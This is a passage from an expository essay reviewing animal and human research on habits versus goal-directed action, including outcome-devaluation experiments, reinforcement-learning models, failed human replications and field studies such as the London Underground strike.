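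More training can also make behavior more sensitive to devaluation. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) tested separate groups of about ten rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training on an interval schedule. Only the rats with eight days of training were sensitive to devaluation. Testing only the 2-day and 8-day groups would therefore have suggested that practice makes behavior more goal-directed.

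*Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports a similar result in a task where a lever signaled food but the rats didn't have to press it to get the food. Rats that tended to approach the lever showed a devaluation effect at the lever only after extended training, though the evidence for the change was fairly weak.

These results make it risky to call an action habitual just because it has been repeated many times. This matters for anyone watching the woman on her walk, who can count only how often she has taken the street.

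### Brain regions, surprises and changes of place

Lesion studies provide further evidence that animals control their actions in two ways. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged one of two neighboring areas of the prefrontal cortex in rats. Damage to the prelimbic area made rats insensitive to devaluation even after little training. Rats with damage to the infralimbic area stayed sensitive after training that made other rats insensitive. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) found that rats also stayed sensitive after damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of a deep brain structure important for learning and selecting actions. In research summarized by Bouton, control passes from the prelimbic area and the inner part of the striatum to the infralimbic area and the outer part as a habit develops.

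Permanent damage to the dorsolateral striatum before training might prevent a habit from forming or prevent the animal from acting on it. Manusky and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by silencing the region only during the tests, using a drug that acts on receptors they had added to its neurons. With the region silenced, overtrained mice pressed less for a drink they had just had their fill of, and also adapted when pressing delayed the drink. The mice had trained with the region working normally, so they must have needed it to act on a habit they had already formed.

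The roles of the prefrontal areas are harder to interpret. In an experiment that Bouton describes, temporarily shutting down the infralimbic area reduced a rat's well-practiced response but not a newer one. Shutting down the prelimbic area reduced the newer response but not the well-practiced one. Devaluation tests showed that both responses were goal-directed, so the familiar division between habits and goals doesn't explain the difference. Bouton concludes that the infralimbic area may matter for any well-practiced behavior, habitual or not.

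He and his colleagues then asked why so much practice hadn't produced a habit. The cause was unexpected food in another box, where the rats had been learning the newer response at the same time. Pellets that arrived there without any response had the same effect. In other experiments, a habitual press became goal-directed again after a single session with a different kind of pellet, or after half an hour of eating irrelevant pellets just before the test.

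This last result suggests a problem with devaluation by satiety. The experimenter has to feed the animal before the test, and an unexpected meal might itself undo the habit. But Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice stayed insensitive to devaluation after 45 minutes of drinking, so this evidently doesn't always happen.

Moving an animal somewhere new can also restore its sensitivity to outcome devaluation. In *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, Thrailkill and Bouton (2014) studied how lever pressing depends on where the animal learned it. Bouton says the animals' habits weakened in a different box, without the old context cues.

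Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats to press a lever for pellets, giving them a little training in one box and much more in a second, which looked, smelled and felt different. They then devalued the pellets in both. The rats pressed habitually in the second box, but in the first they pressed less because they no longer wanted the pellets. In another experiment, devaluation also reduced pressing in a third box, where the rats had never pressed before. The rats had evidently kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, even though they didn't use it in the box where the habit had formed. Bouton argues that this contradicts a recent model by Perez and Dickinson, in which a habit erases such knowledge.

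### When planning gives way to habit

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain estimates an action's value both by planning and by storing a "cached" value learned from past reward, and uses whichever estimate is more certain. Cached values are unreliable at first because they reflect so little experience, so planning controls the action. They become more reliable with practice, while planning always involves some error because an animal can't work through every possible consequence. Eventually the cached value becomes more certain than the planned one, and the action becomes a habit.

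Keramati and colleagues object that the planner in this model keeps computing even when the animal doesn't use the result, so practice would never make decisions faster. But rats learning a maze often stop where the path divides and look back and forth between the options, and they do this less as training continues. Keramati and colleagues therefore proposed that an animal plans only when the expected benefit of planning is greater than the reward it loses by taking the time.

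For example, suppose a rat earns a pellet every 30 seconds and needs half a second to plan, so it loses about 0.017 pellets by planning. Early in training, it estimates from experience that pressing is worth either 0.2 or 1.0 pellets, with equal probability, while the best alternative is worth 0.5. Pressing is better on average, at 0.6. But if the rat found by planning that pressing was worth only 0.2, it would switch and gain 0.3. Since that happens half the time, the rat gains an average of 0.15 pellets by planning, far more than it loses.

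After long training, the rat knows that pressing the lever is worth between 0.9 and 1.0. It would press no matter what planning revealed, so planning gains it nothing and it relies on its cached value. If there is also a second lever worth 0.95, and the first is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 1.0, learning the first lever's value raises the expected reward by 0.025. That is still more than the rat loses by planning, so it keeps planning. This is how the model explains Kosaki and Dickinson's result.

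In simulations by Keramati and colleagues, devaluation changed behavior immediately when the simulated animal had trained for 40 trials, but only after a delay when it had trained for 240. With no food arriving, the overtrained animal lost less by taking time to plan, and its cached values became less useful for telling the actions apart, so it started planning again and changed its behavior. The model assumes that planning always gives the right answer. The researchers admit this is wrong at the very start of a new task, when the animal has no knowledge to plan with.

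They also compared what three accounts predict after long training, when both levers in a two-lever task are available at once:

| Choice | Dickinson | Daw, Niv and Dayan | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
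| Two levers, foods of very different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

The accounts disagree only about the second and fourth cases, which Keramati and colleagues said nobody had yet tested in 2011.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) built a model in which habits store no value and grow stronger through repetition alone. An animal usually starts repeating an action to reach a goal, since it presses a lever many times only if it is rewarded. But once the habit is strong, it can continue without the reward.

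If each press moves the habit's strength a tenth of the way toward 1, its strength after 40 presses is 0.99, the same as the cached value in the earlier example. Ten unrewarded presses would reduce the cached value to 0.34 but make the habit slightly stronger, because the habit weakens only when the animal does something else in the same situation. Under the reversed rule in the mouse experiment, pressing only delayed the drink, so an hour of it should have lowered a cached value. Overtrained mice still pressed more than the others the next day. Their habit may have stored no value, or their cached values may have changed slowly.

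*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that modelers have treated the effect of overtraining as a key test of the three models by Daw, Keramati and Miller and their colleagues. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because any model that makes habits grow with practice will pass it, even though overtraining doesn't always produce habits in real animals. Bouton's results would be harder to explain. He doubts that existing reinforcement-learning models can account for why predictable rewards create habits when the same number of unpredictable ones don't, and he thinks it remains to be seen whether they can explain the effect of changing the box.

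### What continued pressing leaves open

If a rat presses less in a well-controlled extinction test after the food is devalued, it must have known what the lever produced and cared about it. Continued pressing is harder to interpret, because it is a negative result with the weaknesses that De Houwer pointed out, and because the rat may not yet have learned that it dislikes the food. A comparison group helps. Manusky and colleagues found that the same procedure reduced pressing in mice trained for two days but not in mice trained for seven, which makes it harder to attribute the second result to a failure of the procedure.

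A comparison group doesn't rule out that a rat came to enjoy pressing the lever for its own sake during long training. Giving the rat an aversion to the pellets shouldn't make it dislike pressing, so it would keep pressing in the extinction test, as a rat acting out of habit would. It might still stop when the disgusting pellets returned, if they spoiled its enjoyment.

Bouton's experiments provide some evidence against this explanation. A rat that enjoys pressing should also enjoy it in another box with the same sort of lever, but moving the rat made its pressing depend on the pellets again. Someone could reply that the rat enjoys pressing only in the old box, just as the woman might like the longer street only when she sets out from her old office. It is harder to see why eating an unrelated food for half an hour would stop a rat from enjoying the lever.

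## Outcome-devaluation experiments with people

An experimenter can ask a person, but not a rat, whether she still wants the food. But a person also knows that she is in an experiment, that nobody will make her eat what she earns and that she will be hungry again later. Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people with the methods that work in rats. They also disagree about whether the people who kept pressing for a devalued food were acting from habit.

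### Three days of pressing for snacks

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rats' task for 32 people who enjoyed both chocolate and corn chips. The researchers asked them to fast for at least six hours before lying in a brain scanner, where they pressed keys to earn M&Ms and Fritos. The cues were intricate abstract patterns called fractals. One went with M&Ms and one key, another with Fritos and a different key, and a third meant it was time to rest.

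While a fractal was on the screen, participants could press as often as they liked. Each second, a snack had a one-in-ten chance of becoming available, and the next press earned it. A picture of the snack then appeared. After the session, participants ate the snacks they had earned.

One group trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The other trained for four sessions a day over three days, six times as much. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for a three-minute extinction test.

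Participants with one day of training now pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while those with three days pressed about equally for both snacks. Tricomi and colleagues concluded that overtraining had produced a habit. Participants' ratings showed that the eaten snack had lost more of its appeal than the other, and the loss was about the same in both groups. The researchers acknowledged that participants might have given the ratings they thought the experimenter wanted.

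The scans fit this conclusion. Over the three days, part of the putamen responded more and more strongly when a fractal signaled that it was time to press. This region corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum, which rats need for habits. A region at the front of the brain became more active as a reward approached, and this response did not clearly change with practice. Tricomi and colleagues suggested that people may remain aware of what an outcome is worth even when a habit controls what they do. But the test was too short to provide usable scans, so this evidence comes entirely from training, when everyone still wanted both snacks.

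### The effect of training fails to reappear

For years this was the only published experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to outcome devaluation. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to reproduce the effect. From the size of the original effect, they calculated that 16 people would give an 80% chance of detecting it. They tested at least 24 in each group because small studies can exaggerate effect sizes.

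In the first experiment, 74 students could avoid an electric shock to the left or right wrist by pressing the correct foot pedal in time. One group practiced twice with each signal, and the other practiced 33 times with each. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that they would get no more shocks there. A person acting from habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist. The second experiment used a loud noise instead of a shock, and the third used a task in which researchers tell people that an outcome has lost its value. The last two repeated the snack experiment outside the scanner.

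These failures also affect how to interpret some findings about patients. In earlier work with the shock task, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept avoiding the disconnected shock more than other people did, but only after extra training. They seemed to form habits unusually fast. If extra training doesn't strengthen habits in this sort of task, a better explanation may be difficulty with goal-directed control.

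*Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also reports that, in a study of avoidance, giving some participants five times as much training as others made no difference to how habitually they responded. All the training took place in one session, however, and several sessions might be necessary for extra training to have an effect.

The largest attempt was *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (2022), by Pool, Gera and colleagues, including Tricomi herself. They repeated the snack experiment in four laboratories, with 306 participants in the combined analysis. They had preregistered their main analysis, committing to a hypothesis and a method before they had the results. They expected people with three days of training to adjust less to the devaluation than people with one day. None of the five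 data sets showed a significant difference. In all five, participants on average pressed less for the snack they had just eaten than for the other.

In an exploratory analysis that wasn't preregistered, Pool and colleagues then combined their results with those of the two earlier reports on the same task, for a total of 402 people. The effect of devaluation was 0.54 standard deviations after one day of training and 0.41 after three. The difference is in the direction that Tricomi and colleagues found, but it could easily be due to chance.

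Gera and colleagues (2023) ran a direct replication in the scanner. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) report in *The evaluation of devaluation* that the results were almost identical to Pool's. People reduced their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts after short and long training.

### Habits within a day, or food that people still wanted

On average, people seemed to stay goal-directed however long they trained. But an average can hide large differences between individuals, so Pool and colleagues also gave each participant a score: the change in pressing for the snack that was still valued minus the change in pressing for the devalued one. Suppose a woman presses twice a second for each snack before the devaluation. Her score is 2 if she then stops pressing for the devalued snack and doesn't change her pressing for the other, and zero if she goes on pressing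 equally for both.

An exploratory statistical analysis divided the participants into two clusters. The scores of 212 people were close to zero, while the other 94 had clearly adjusted to the devaluation. The low scorers made up 68% of the group with one day of training and 71% of the group with three. Pool and colleagues suggested that most people had already formed a habit on the first day, so two more days couldn't strengthen it much and the comparison between the groups showed no effect of extra training. They noted that the snacks arrived on an interval schedule, which produces habits quickly in rodents. Gera and colleagues found similar clusters and drew the same conclusion.

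Pool and colleagues also had questionnaires about stress, anxiety and impulsivity from 199 participants. In another exploratory analysis, people with little anxiety, worry and similar distress became less sensitive to devaluation with longer training, as Tricomi's participants had. People with high levels of such distress were already insensitive after one day. Since anxious people seem less willing to volunteer for brain scans, this might explain why the effect of training appeared inside a scanner and not in an ordinary testing room. However, the effect didn't appear in Gera's experiment, which also took place in a scanner, and this is evidence against that explanation.

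Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think the low scorers hadn't formed a habit and simply still wanted the snack. They point out that a habit that became rigid after half an hour in a new situation would be harmful. Even if people could form one that fast, three days of practice should make it stronger than one day, and a good test should detect the difference.

They also describe several reasons why someone might keep pressing for a snack after apparently eating her fill. She may want to eat it later, or believe a higher total means she has done better in the experiment. She may be bored and prefer pressing a key to sitting still. Or she may never have been full, because she stopped eating early out of embarrassment or to get the session over with.

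Researchers had checked the ratings mainly for whole groups, so the devaluation may have failed for some people without being noticed. Suppose it lowers a snack's rating by five points for 60 people out of 100 and has no effect on the other 40. The average falls by three points, so the procedure appears to have worked. If none of these people has a habit, the 60 will stop pressing and the 40, who still want the snack, will continue. An experimenter who trusts the average will conclude that 40% of the group are acting from habit.

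### Turning gold into a loss

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the snacks with money. Students at the University of Málaga pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars. The two were worth the same, and participants could earn up to €15. One group trained for two blocks on one day and the other for 12 blocks over three days. Before the test, participants read that a crisis had arrived and that acquiring gold would now reduce their money. Unlike with snacks, they couldn't save the gold for later or still have an appetite for it.

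The experiment began with 123 students. Following their preregistered plan, the researchers excluded 16 who hadn't learned which fractal led to which reward. Of the remaining 107, 55 had the shorter training and 52 the longer.

Their first preregistered hypothesis was that training would not change how much people adjusted, and they found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that training has no effect, since a Bayesian comparison favored the model without a training effect by only 1.6 to 1. Their second hypothesis was that they would find a single cluster of goal-directed people, but they found two clusters, one of 71 people who adjusted strongly and another of 36 who adjusted less.

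Most of the 36 had still reduced their pressing more for the devalued reward than for the other. Their average score was similar to that of people the earlier studies had classed as sensitive to devaluation. They also made up a smaller share of the group with 12 blocks of training (23%) than of the group with two (44%), a difference that just reached statistical significance. Pool's explanation doesn't predict this, because people who have formed a habit on the first day shouldn't lose it by practicing for two more days. The researchers suggest that the participants with more practice knew the task better and found the announcement less confusing.

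Some of the 36 never pressed for gold during the test. They ended up in the wrong cluster because they had pressed very little from the beginning. A participant who presses once every five seconds for each reward and then stops pressing for gold scores only 0.2, although no larger adjustment was possible.

The link between the success of the devaluation and people's behavior comes from exploratory analyses. Between the announcement and the test, participants rated how pleasant they found each reward. The 36 rated gold as more pleasant than the 71 did, though both groups preferred diamonds. Across all participants, the gap between the two ratings correlated at 0.32 with how much they adjusted. Because the ratings came first, participants could not have chosen them to justify their behavior in the test.

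In another exploratory analysis, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reexamined the data from the snack experiments. The more a person's liking had shifted away from the devalued snack and toward the other one, the more she adjusted her pressing, with a correlation of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The drop in people's hunger did not correlate significantly with their behavior in either dataset. In Gera's data, people who didn't adjust their pressing also rated the devalued snack as more pleasant afterward than those who did. In Pool's data, they seem instead to have lost more liking for the snack that was supposed to keep its value, though that difference was not reliable. Eating a lot of one snack can make another less attractive, and a person who wants both equally has no reason to press more for either.

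These correlations support the explanation, but they are too small to establish it. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. A single rating is a crude measure of how much somebody wants something, so the true relationship may well be stronger. But habit could still account for some of the remaining differences.

The money experiment is also hard to compare with the snack experiments. The researchers didn't include a group that did the original procedure with snacks, and they acknowledge that being told about a loss might encourage deliberation in a way that eating doesn't. They reply that the tasks that do detect an effect of training also use instructions. Even so, the prospect of losing money might give people a reason to suppress a habit that they wouldn't suppress just to avoid a few unwanted corn chips. In that case,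 both kinds of experiment could produce equally strong habits, but only the snack experiments would reveal them.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues have the better explanation of the low scorers, because it accounts for the ratings and doesn't require people to form rigid habits in half an hour. It doesn't explain Tricomi's original result, because the devaluation would have had to fail more often after three days of training than after one, and the ratings didn't show this. With only 31 people in the main analysis, the original difference could have been due to chance.

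### When an experimenter mistakes a goal for a habit

The observer mistakes the woman's habit for a liking, but an experimenter who measures habits can make the reverse error and mistake a goal for a habit. He assumes that a participant's only possible goal is to enjoy a snack now. If she keeps pressing after he removes that goal, he concludes that she has none, even though he hasn't measured whether she wanted the snack for tomorrow.

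In an experiment by Hogarth and Chase, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, smokers kept responding to cues for tobacco after they had smoked as much as they wanted. They knew they would want to smoke again soon, so it made sense to collect cigarettes while they could. Eder and Dignath likewise found that devaluation changes people's behavior less when they can take the reward home. Tricomi's participants also received their snacks only after the session.

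The same problem may affect research on stress. Schwabe and Wolf found that stress made people less sensitive to devaluation by satiation, as would be expected if stress encourages habits. But when Buabang and colleagues devalued the food by making it taste bad, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. The results may differ because some people in the earlier experiment still wanted the food after satiation.

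A person can also have a good reason to keep pressing when it becomes less effective. Some researchers test for habit by weakening the connection between an action and its reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes a case where pressing first raises the probability of a reward by 0.6 and later by only 0.3. If pressing has no downside, someone who wants the reward should press just as much as before. An experimenter who expects that person to press less will mistake a sensible choice for a habit.

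In the shock experiment, pressing the pedal for a disconnected electrode made sense for anyone who wasn't sure the danger had passed. De Wit and colleagues asked participants afterward how confident they had been that the signal no longer meant a shock. Questions like this help identify participants' goals, but only those the researcher has thought of. For example, a researcher who asks participants how pleasant they find gold won't learn that one of them was pressing out of boredom.

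Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore recommend making the devalued outcome something people actively want to avoid, and then checking that the devaluation worked for each participant. Boredom might make someone press for a snack she doesn't want, but it is unlikely to make her press for something she believes will cost her money.

### Answering before there is time to think

If people can suppress a habit when they have time to think, a self-paced test may not detect it. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) therefore controlled how long people had to prepare each response. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, participants learned which of four responses went with each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four consecutive days. Hardwick's team then changed the correct responses for two of the stimuli.

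When participants had very little time to respond to a stimulus, those with four days of practice gave the old response by mistake more often than those with one session. When they had longer to prepare, the amount of practice made no difference. A preference for the old response or a misunderstanding of the new rule can't easily explain this, because the same people followed the new rule correctly when they had more time.

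People can overcome the effect of extra training within a few seconds. In the experiments in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants had to switch between two sets of responses, one of which they had practiced more. When they answered within about half a second to a second, overtrained participants were drawn more strongly to the more practiced responses than moderately trained participants were. The difference had largely disappeared by about two and a half to three seconds. This also helps to rule out the possibility that long training had merely tired people or made them worse at pursuing a goal, since that should have affected their slower answers as well.

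A habit can also slow a response without changing it. Luque and colleagues (2020) found that people who responded correctly after an outcome had lost its value took longer to do so than when responding for an outcome that had kept its value. This delay grew with training but appeared only under time pressure. Martínez-López and colleagues similarly found that overtrained people needed more time to produce a correct new response. An observer who recorded only which keys people pressed would see no sign of a habit in either experiment.

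Time pressure may not be the only reason these tasks work. In the snack experiment, a participant only has to refrain from pressing, whereas in Hardwick's task she must replace the response she learned with a different one. Du and Haith found that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than starting it. If they are right, the snack experiment may mostly test whether people start a response, which is less prone to habit.

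Hardwick's task also differs from outcome devaluation in that it changes which response is correct but leaves the reward unchanged, so participants want to be right as much as before. Their mistakes show that a practiced response can interfere with what someone is trying to do, but not that the person would keep working for something they no longer want.

### Habits that people bring with them

*Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi, 2020) avoided the problem of training people by using an association most people have spent years learning, that green means go and red means stop. In the first experiment, 25 students pressed a key for a green traffic light and held back for a red one, and did the reverse in another phase. Another 25 did the same with blue and purple lights, which have no such meaning.

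Each light stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds, and a press counted only if it came within that time. Each phase had 100 lights that required a press and 20 that required holding back, so participants got used to pressing. Those with the familiar colors pressed by mistake more often when green meant stop than when red did. The average difference was fairly large, about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the differences between individuals. With blue and purple, it made no significant difference which color meant stop.

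However, if a habit of going at green caused the mistakes, people should have held back less reliably at green than at blue or purple, and they didn't. The only difference was that they held back more reliably at red. So the familiar colors may have helped when they matched the rule without doing any harm when they didn't. Ceceli and colleagues suggest that the experiment had too few participants to detect the harm.

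In a second experiment, the researchers again compared familiar and new colors, and the difference in mistaken presses narrowly missed statistical significance. They also told some participants their score before reversing the rule, which helped them press at red but not hold back at green. When the researchers added a monetary incentive to the feedback in a third experiment, people with the familiar colors could follow the reversed rule. Money can evidently help people overcome a strong association even when they have less than half a second to respond. This makes it more plausible that the threat of losing money suppressed some habits in the experiment with gold bars.

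### When nobody is in a hurry

Unlike someone who has to answer within 400 milliseconds, the woman on her way home could stand at the corner for a minute if she wanted to. In the laboratory, people given a few seconds usually do what they currently want. Someone might conclude that people who aren't in a hurry rarely act from habit, and that the observer was right to infer a liking.

But people who have time to think may not use it. In the experiment with gold bars, participants read that gold would now cost them money, rated how they felt about it and went straight into the test, so they had a very strong prompt to think about what they were doing. Nobody reminds the woman at the corner that the bakery has closed. She read the notice weeks ago, and tonight she may be thinking about work. Tricomi and colleagues give the example of someone who steps out of an elevator at the wrong floor because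 the doors have opened, and that person needn't be in a hurry either.

People may also think less when little depends on the answer, as Keramati and colleagues' model of planning in rats would predict. A wrong turn delays the woman by only four minutes, and she has no reason to check her route unless something makes her suspect a mistake. Learning that a key will now lose them money gives participants in an experiment a strong reason to think before pressing it.

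Laboratory habits are also very new. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits form through practice in familiar places, spread over weeks or months. Laboratory training usually packs the practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar room. The traffic-light experiments use an older association, but they test it under severe time pressure. None of these experiments shows how often a months-old habit controls what people do when they have plenty of time and nothing draws their attention to the choice.

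They do suggest that an observer should pay attention to how the woman turns as well as where. If she stops at the corner, looks down both streets for several seconds and then takes the longer one, she has probably had time to overrule a habit, so she is more likely to have a reason for going that way. If she turns without slowing down, the observer can't tell whether she would have chosen the same street had she thought about it.

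## Everyday actions that outlast their purpose

Field studies can examine habits that people have had for years, in places where nobody is hurrying them, but researchers have less control. They can't make a commuter dislike her train, for example, and they often have to rely on what people say they want.

### How much of a day is habitual

How often an observer mistakes a habit for a preference depends partly on how much behavior is habitual. In *Habits in Everyday Life* (2002), Wood, Quinn and Kashy gave American students watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling, how often they had done the same thing in the past month, and whether they usually did it in the same place. In the first study, 70 students kept the diary for one day and listed one activity at a time. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and could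 list several at a time.

Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it almost every day, usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of activities in the first study and 43% in the second. The researchers had expected the second figure to be higher, because people allowed to name only one activity tend to pick the one that needs their attention.

An observer would have no trouble inferring the goals behind much of the behavior the definition covers. For example, it includes 88% of the entries about washing, dressing and similar activities. A student who brushes her teeth at the same sink every morning counts as acting from habit, but she presumably still wants clean teeth. The definition also leaves out some real habits. If someone lights a cigarette after every coffee, the coffee is a context cue, but the habit doesn't count if she isn't usually in the same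 place.

The students thought less about activities that met the definition of a habit. In the first study, their minds were on something else during 60% of habits and 29% of other activities. In the second, the figures were 51% and 36%. Habits might be easier activities, so the researchers looked separately at driving and watching television, which students did habitually about half the time. Their minds were elsewhere 64% of the time when they did these things habitually and 46% when they didn't. Students also rated habits as less important to their personal goals, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. But people can pursue a goal without thinking about it, so mind-wandering doesn't show that a habit has lost its purpose.

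Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked more directly about intention. Six times a day for a week, 105 people in the UK and Australia reported what they were doing, whether habit had prompted it, whether habit was helping them do it, and whether they intended to do it. Habit had prompted 65% of the actions and helped with 88%, and 76% matched the person's intentions.

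At least 41% of the actions must have been both prompted by habit and intended, and at most 24% can have been prompted by habit but not intended. If the reports are accurate, habit prompts most of people's actions, but they still intend about three-quarters of what they do. An observer who assumes that an action was intended will therefore usually be right, but could still be wrong about why the person intended it.

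An observer who infers people's goals from their actions will be less accurate on some days than on others. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe an earlier two-week study in which Rebar's team recorded people's daily intentions to exercise and measured their movement with an accelerometer. On days when people strongly intended to exercise, the strength of their exercise habits made no difference to how active they were. On days when their intentions were weak, people with stronger habits were more active. If the observer sees someone out running on one of those days, he will probably overestimate how much she wanted to go.

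### Stale popcorn at the cinema

In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues used popcorn to test outcome devaluation outside the laboratory. They told 98 people at a campus cinema that they were studying personality and taste in movies, and gave each person water and a box of popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after the participants watched 15 minutes of trailers. Another 60 people did the same in a meeting room, but watched music videos instead.

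Afterward, the participants rated the popcorn from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good) and reported how often they ate popcorn at the movies, which was the measure of habit. On average, people with stronger habits rated the fresh popcorn 3.66 and the stale popcorn 2.70, while people with weaker habits rated them 3.33 and 2.83. So people with stronger habits disliked the stale popcorn at least as much as the others did.

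In a second experiment, 89 people ate in the cinema from a box with a handle. The researchers told them which hand to hold it with, so that participants ate with their left hand in half of the sessions and their right hand in the other half. Some therefore had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use.

The table gives the researchers' estimates of how much less popcorn people ate when it was stale, in percentage points of the box. A negative number means they ate more when it was stale.

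| Condition | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Meeting room | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 | 1 | −9 |
| Cinema, other hand | 0 | 6 | 13 |

Suppose the observer sits in the cinema and sees only how much people eat. When someone with a weak habit leaves most of her stale popcorn, he correctly concludes that she doesn't like it. But people with strong habits ate about 63% of the box. The difference in how much they ate of fresh and stale popcorn was small enough to be due to chance, so he will conclude that they like both about equally. Most people would probably agree with him, since 17 of 22 people in a pilot study said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tastes good.

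He would correct his mistake if he watched people like them in the meeting room, where those with strong habits ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. He could also correct it in the cinema by watching them eat with their non-dominant hand. Neal and colleagues think that people can't carry out a practiced movement automatically with that hand, so they have to pay attention to what they are doing and then act on what they like. People with weak habits ate so little with their non-dominant hand that staleness could hardly reduce the amount further.

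The experiments have some weaknesses. The researchers recruited the cinema group at the cinema and the meeting-room group through flyers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also asked about habits after the popcorn, when people who had just eaten most of a box might have been more likely to say they ate it regularly. In both experiments, the effect of habit on how people responded to staleness differed significantly between conditions. But neither result remained statistically significant when the researchers accounted for how much each person liked the popcorn. They suggest that the second experiment was too small for this analysis.

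Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, is more doubtful, concluding that the finding that habits persist after people stop valuing the result doesn't reliably replicate in real-world contexts. However, two of the three studies he cites are the laboratory experiments by De Wit and Gera and their colleagues, and we can't infer much from them about someone who has eaten popcorn at the movies since childhood.

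Everyday mistakes also provide some evidence. Wood, Mazar and Neal cite a survey in which a quarter of consumers said they had failed to use a new product as they intended because they fell back on what they used to do. An observer would have assumed that these people preferred the old way. In another study, smokers in British pubs reported starting to light a cigarette indoors even after this was banned. This habit wouldn't mislead an observer about what they wanted, because most of them probably did want a cigarette.

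### When a move breaks a routine

Neal and colleagues changed people's surroundings for 15 minutes. Moving to another city changes a person's surroundings permanently, and researchers can follow what happens to routines people developed on their own.

Wood, Tam and Witt (2005) studied students who transferred to a new university. According to a summary by Wood, Mazar and Neal, students with strong exercise habits who exercised in much the same surroundings as before, for example on an indoor track at both universities, kept exercising whether or not they strongly intended to. When the surroundings changed, students with strong habits kept exercising only if they strongly intended to. The same happened with watching television, which takes no willpower.

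Some students may have stopped exercising simply because the move made it less convenient. If the new gym was a bus ride away, a student who only mildly wanted to exercise could sensibly decide not to bother. The researchers found no link between changes of surroundings and students' intentions, so the students who stopped hadn't just lost interest, but this doesn't rule out inconvenience as the reason.

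The students whose surroundings stayed the same are better evidence of habit, because they kept exercising without much intention to do so, and inconvenience can't explain that. An observer at the old track would have learned little about how much any of them wanted to exercise. At an unfamiliar gym, he could be more confident that the students who turned up wanted to exercise. Those who stayed away might have wanted to as well, but not enough to make the trip.

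### When a strike forces people to look around

On February 5 and 6, 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow people who had taken the Underground every working morning in the weeks around the strike. Every station was open again by Friday, February 7, so anyone who preferred their old route could return to it.

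A significant fraction of these commuters kept their new routes. Larcom and colleagues argue that these people must prefer the new route, since they could now choose either. Two days is also too short to form a new habit. So an observer who had watched them in January would have been wrong to conclude that they were taking the route they liked best.

Many of the commuters may have kept to a worse route before the strike because they didn't know about the better one, rather than out of habit. The Underground map shows how the lines connect but distorts distances. The researchers cite an estimate that the correlation between distances on the map and real distances is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square stations are 260 meters apart, yet people still pay to ride between them. In the version of the study published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Larcom and colleagues report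 that the lasting changes were greater among commuters who lived where the map was more distorted.

Someone who wrongly thinks the next station is far away is acting on a false belief, as Harold was when he walked toward a food truck that had moved. She will change her route when she learns the truth, unlike the woman who keeps walking past the closed bakery.

The commuters who switched didn't behave like people with strong habits. On Friday morning they left the same homes for the same jobs, with all the old cues back, and still took the new route. Any strong habits the strike revealed belonged to people who found a better route and then went back to the worse one. The travel records don't show which commuters did this and which went back because their old route really was the best.

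It still seems odd that people who made the same journey every day hadn't already found the better route. In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2015), the researchers consider whether this was rational. Trying a new route takes effort and might make you late, so it can be sensible to stop looking once you have one that is good enough. But they think the effort and risk of searching are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

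Habit may partly explain why people keep taking the same route. A commuter who heads for the same platform every morning without thinking about it is unlikely to wonder whether there is a quicker way. She may also underestimate how useful it would be to try others. Either way, her daily journey shows at most that she prefers her route to the others she knows about.

### When the means becomes an end

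People may also come to like an action itself, apart from what it used to bring them. Allport made this idea famous in 1937 as the "functional autonomy of motives". His examples include a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and now longs for it, although he no longer needs the money. He also describes a miser who learned to save when he was poor and keeps hoarding after he becomes rich, and a workman who can't bring himself to do a shoddy job, even though his income no longer depends on doing good work.

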